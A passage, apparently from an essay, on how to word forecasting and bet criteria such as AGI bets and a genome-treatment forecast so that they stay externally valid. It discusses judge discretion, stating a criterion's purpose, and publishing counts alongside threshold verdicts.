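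Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call a measurement externally valid if it corresponds to the real-world thing it is supposed to capture. A precise criterion can have little external validity, and rewarding people for meeting it can make the problem worse. For example, a company that stood to gain from reaching 10,000 patients could do so by giving away a treatment of little medical value.

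One solution is to give the judges more freedom, as Marcus and Brundage did. Their judges can consult anyone they like and consider how general a system is, so a developer who used a trick to meet the letter of a task might still fail. But more freedom also makes it easier for judges to shift their own standards, and nobody may notice because the wording stays the same. Kapor and Kurzweil instead wrote rules so detailed that the judges do little more than talk to the candidates and rank them.

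Another is to state the criterion's purpose next to it, along with what a yes or a no would change. The genome forecast, for example, could include a note that a yes would raise the forecaster's probability of routine genetic enhancement by 2050 from 10 to 15 per cent. Readers would then know from the start that the 10,000 patients are only weak evidence of routine enhancement, the prospect people find exciting. It would also be harder to announce in 2036 that the singularity's biological stage had arrived, or to claim that the stage had always meant something else.

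A sharp threshold also makes small differences look large. If 9,900 people have had the treatment by the deadline, the answer is no, but 100 more would have made it yes. The judges should publish the count as well as the verdict.
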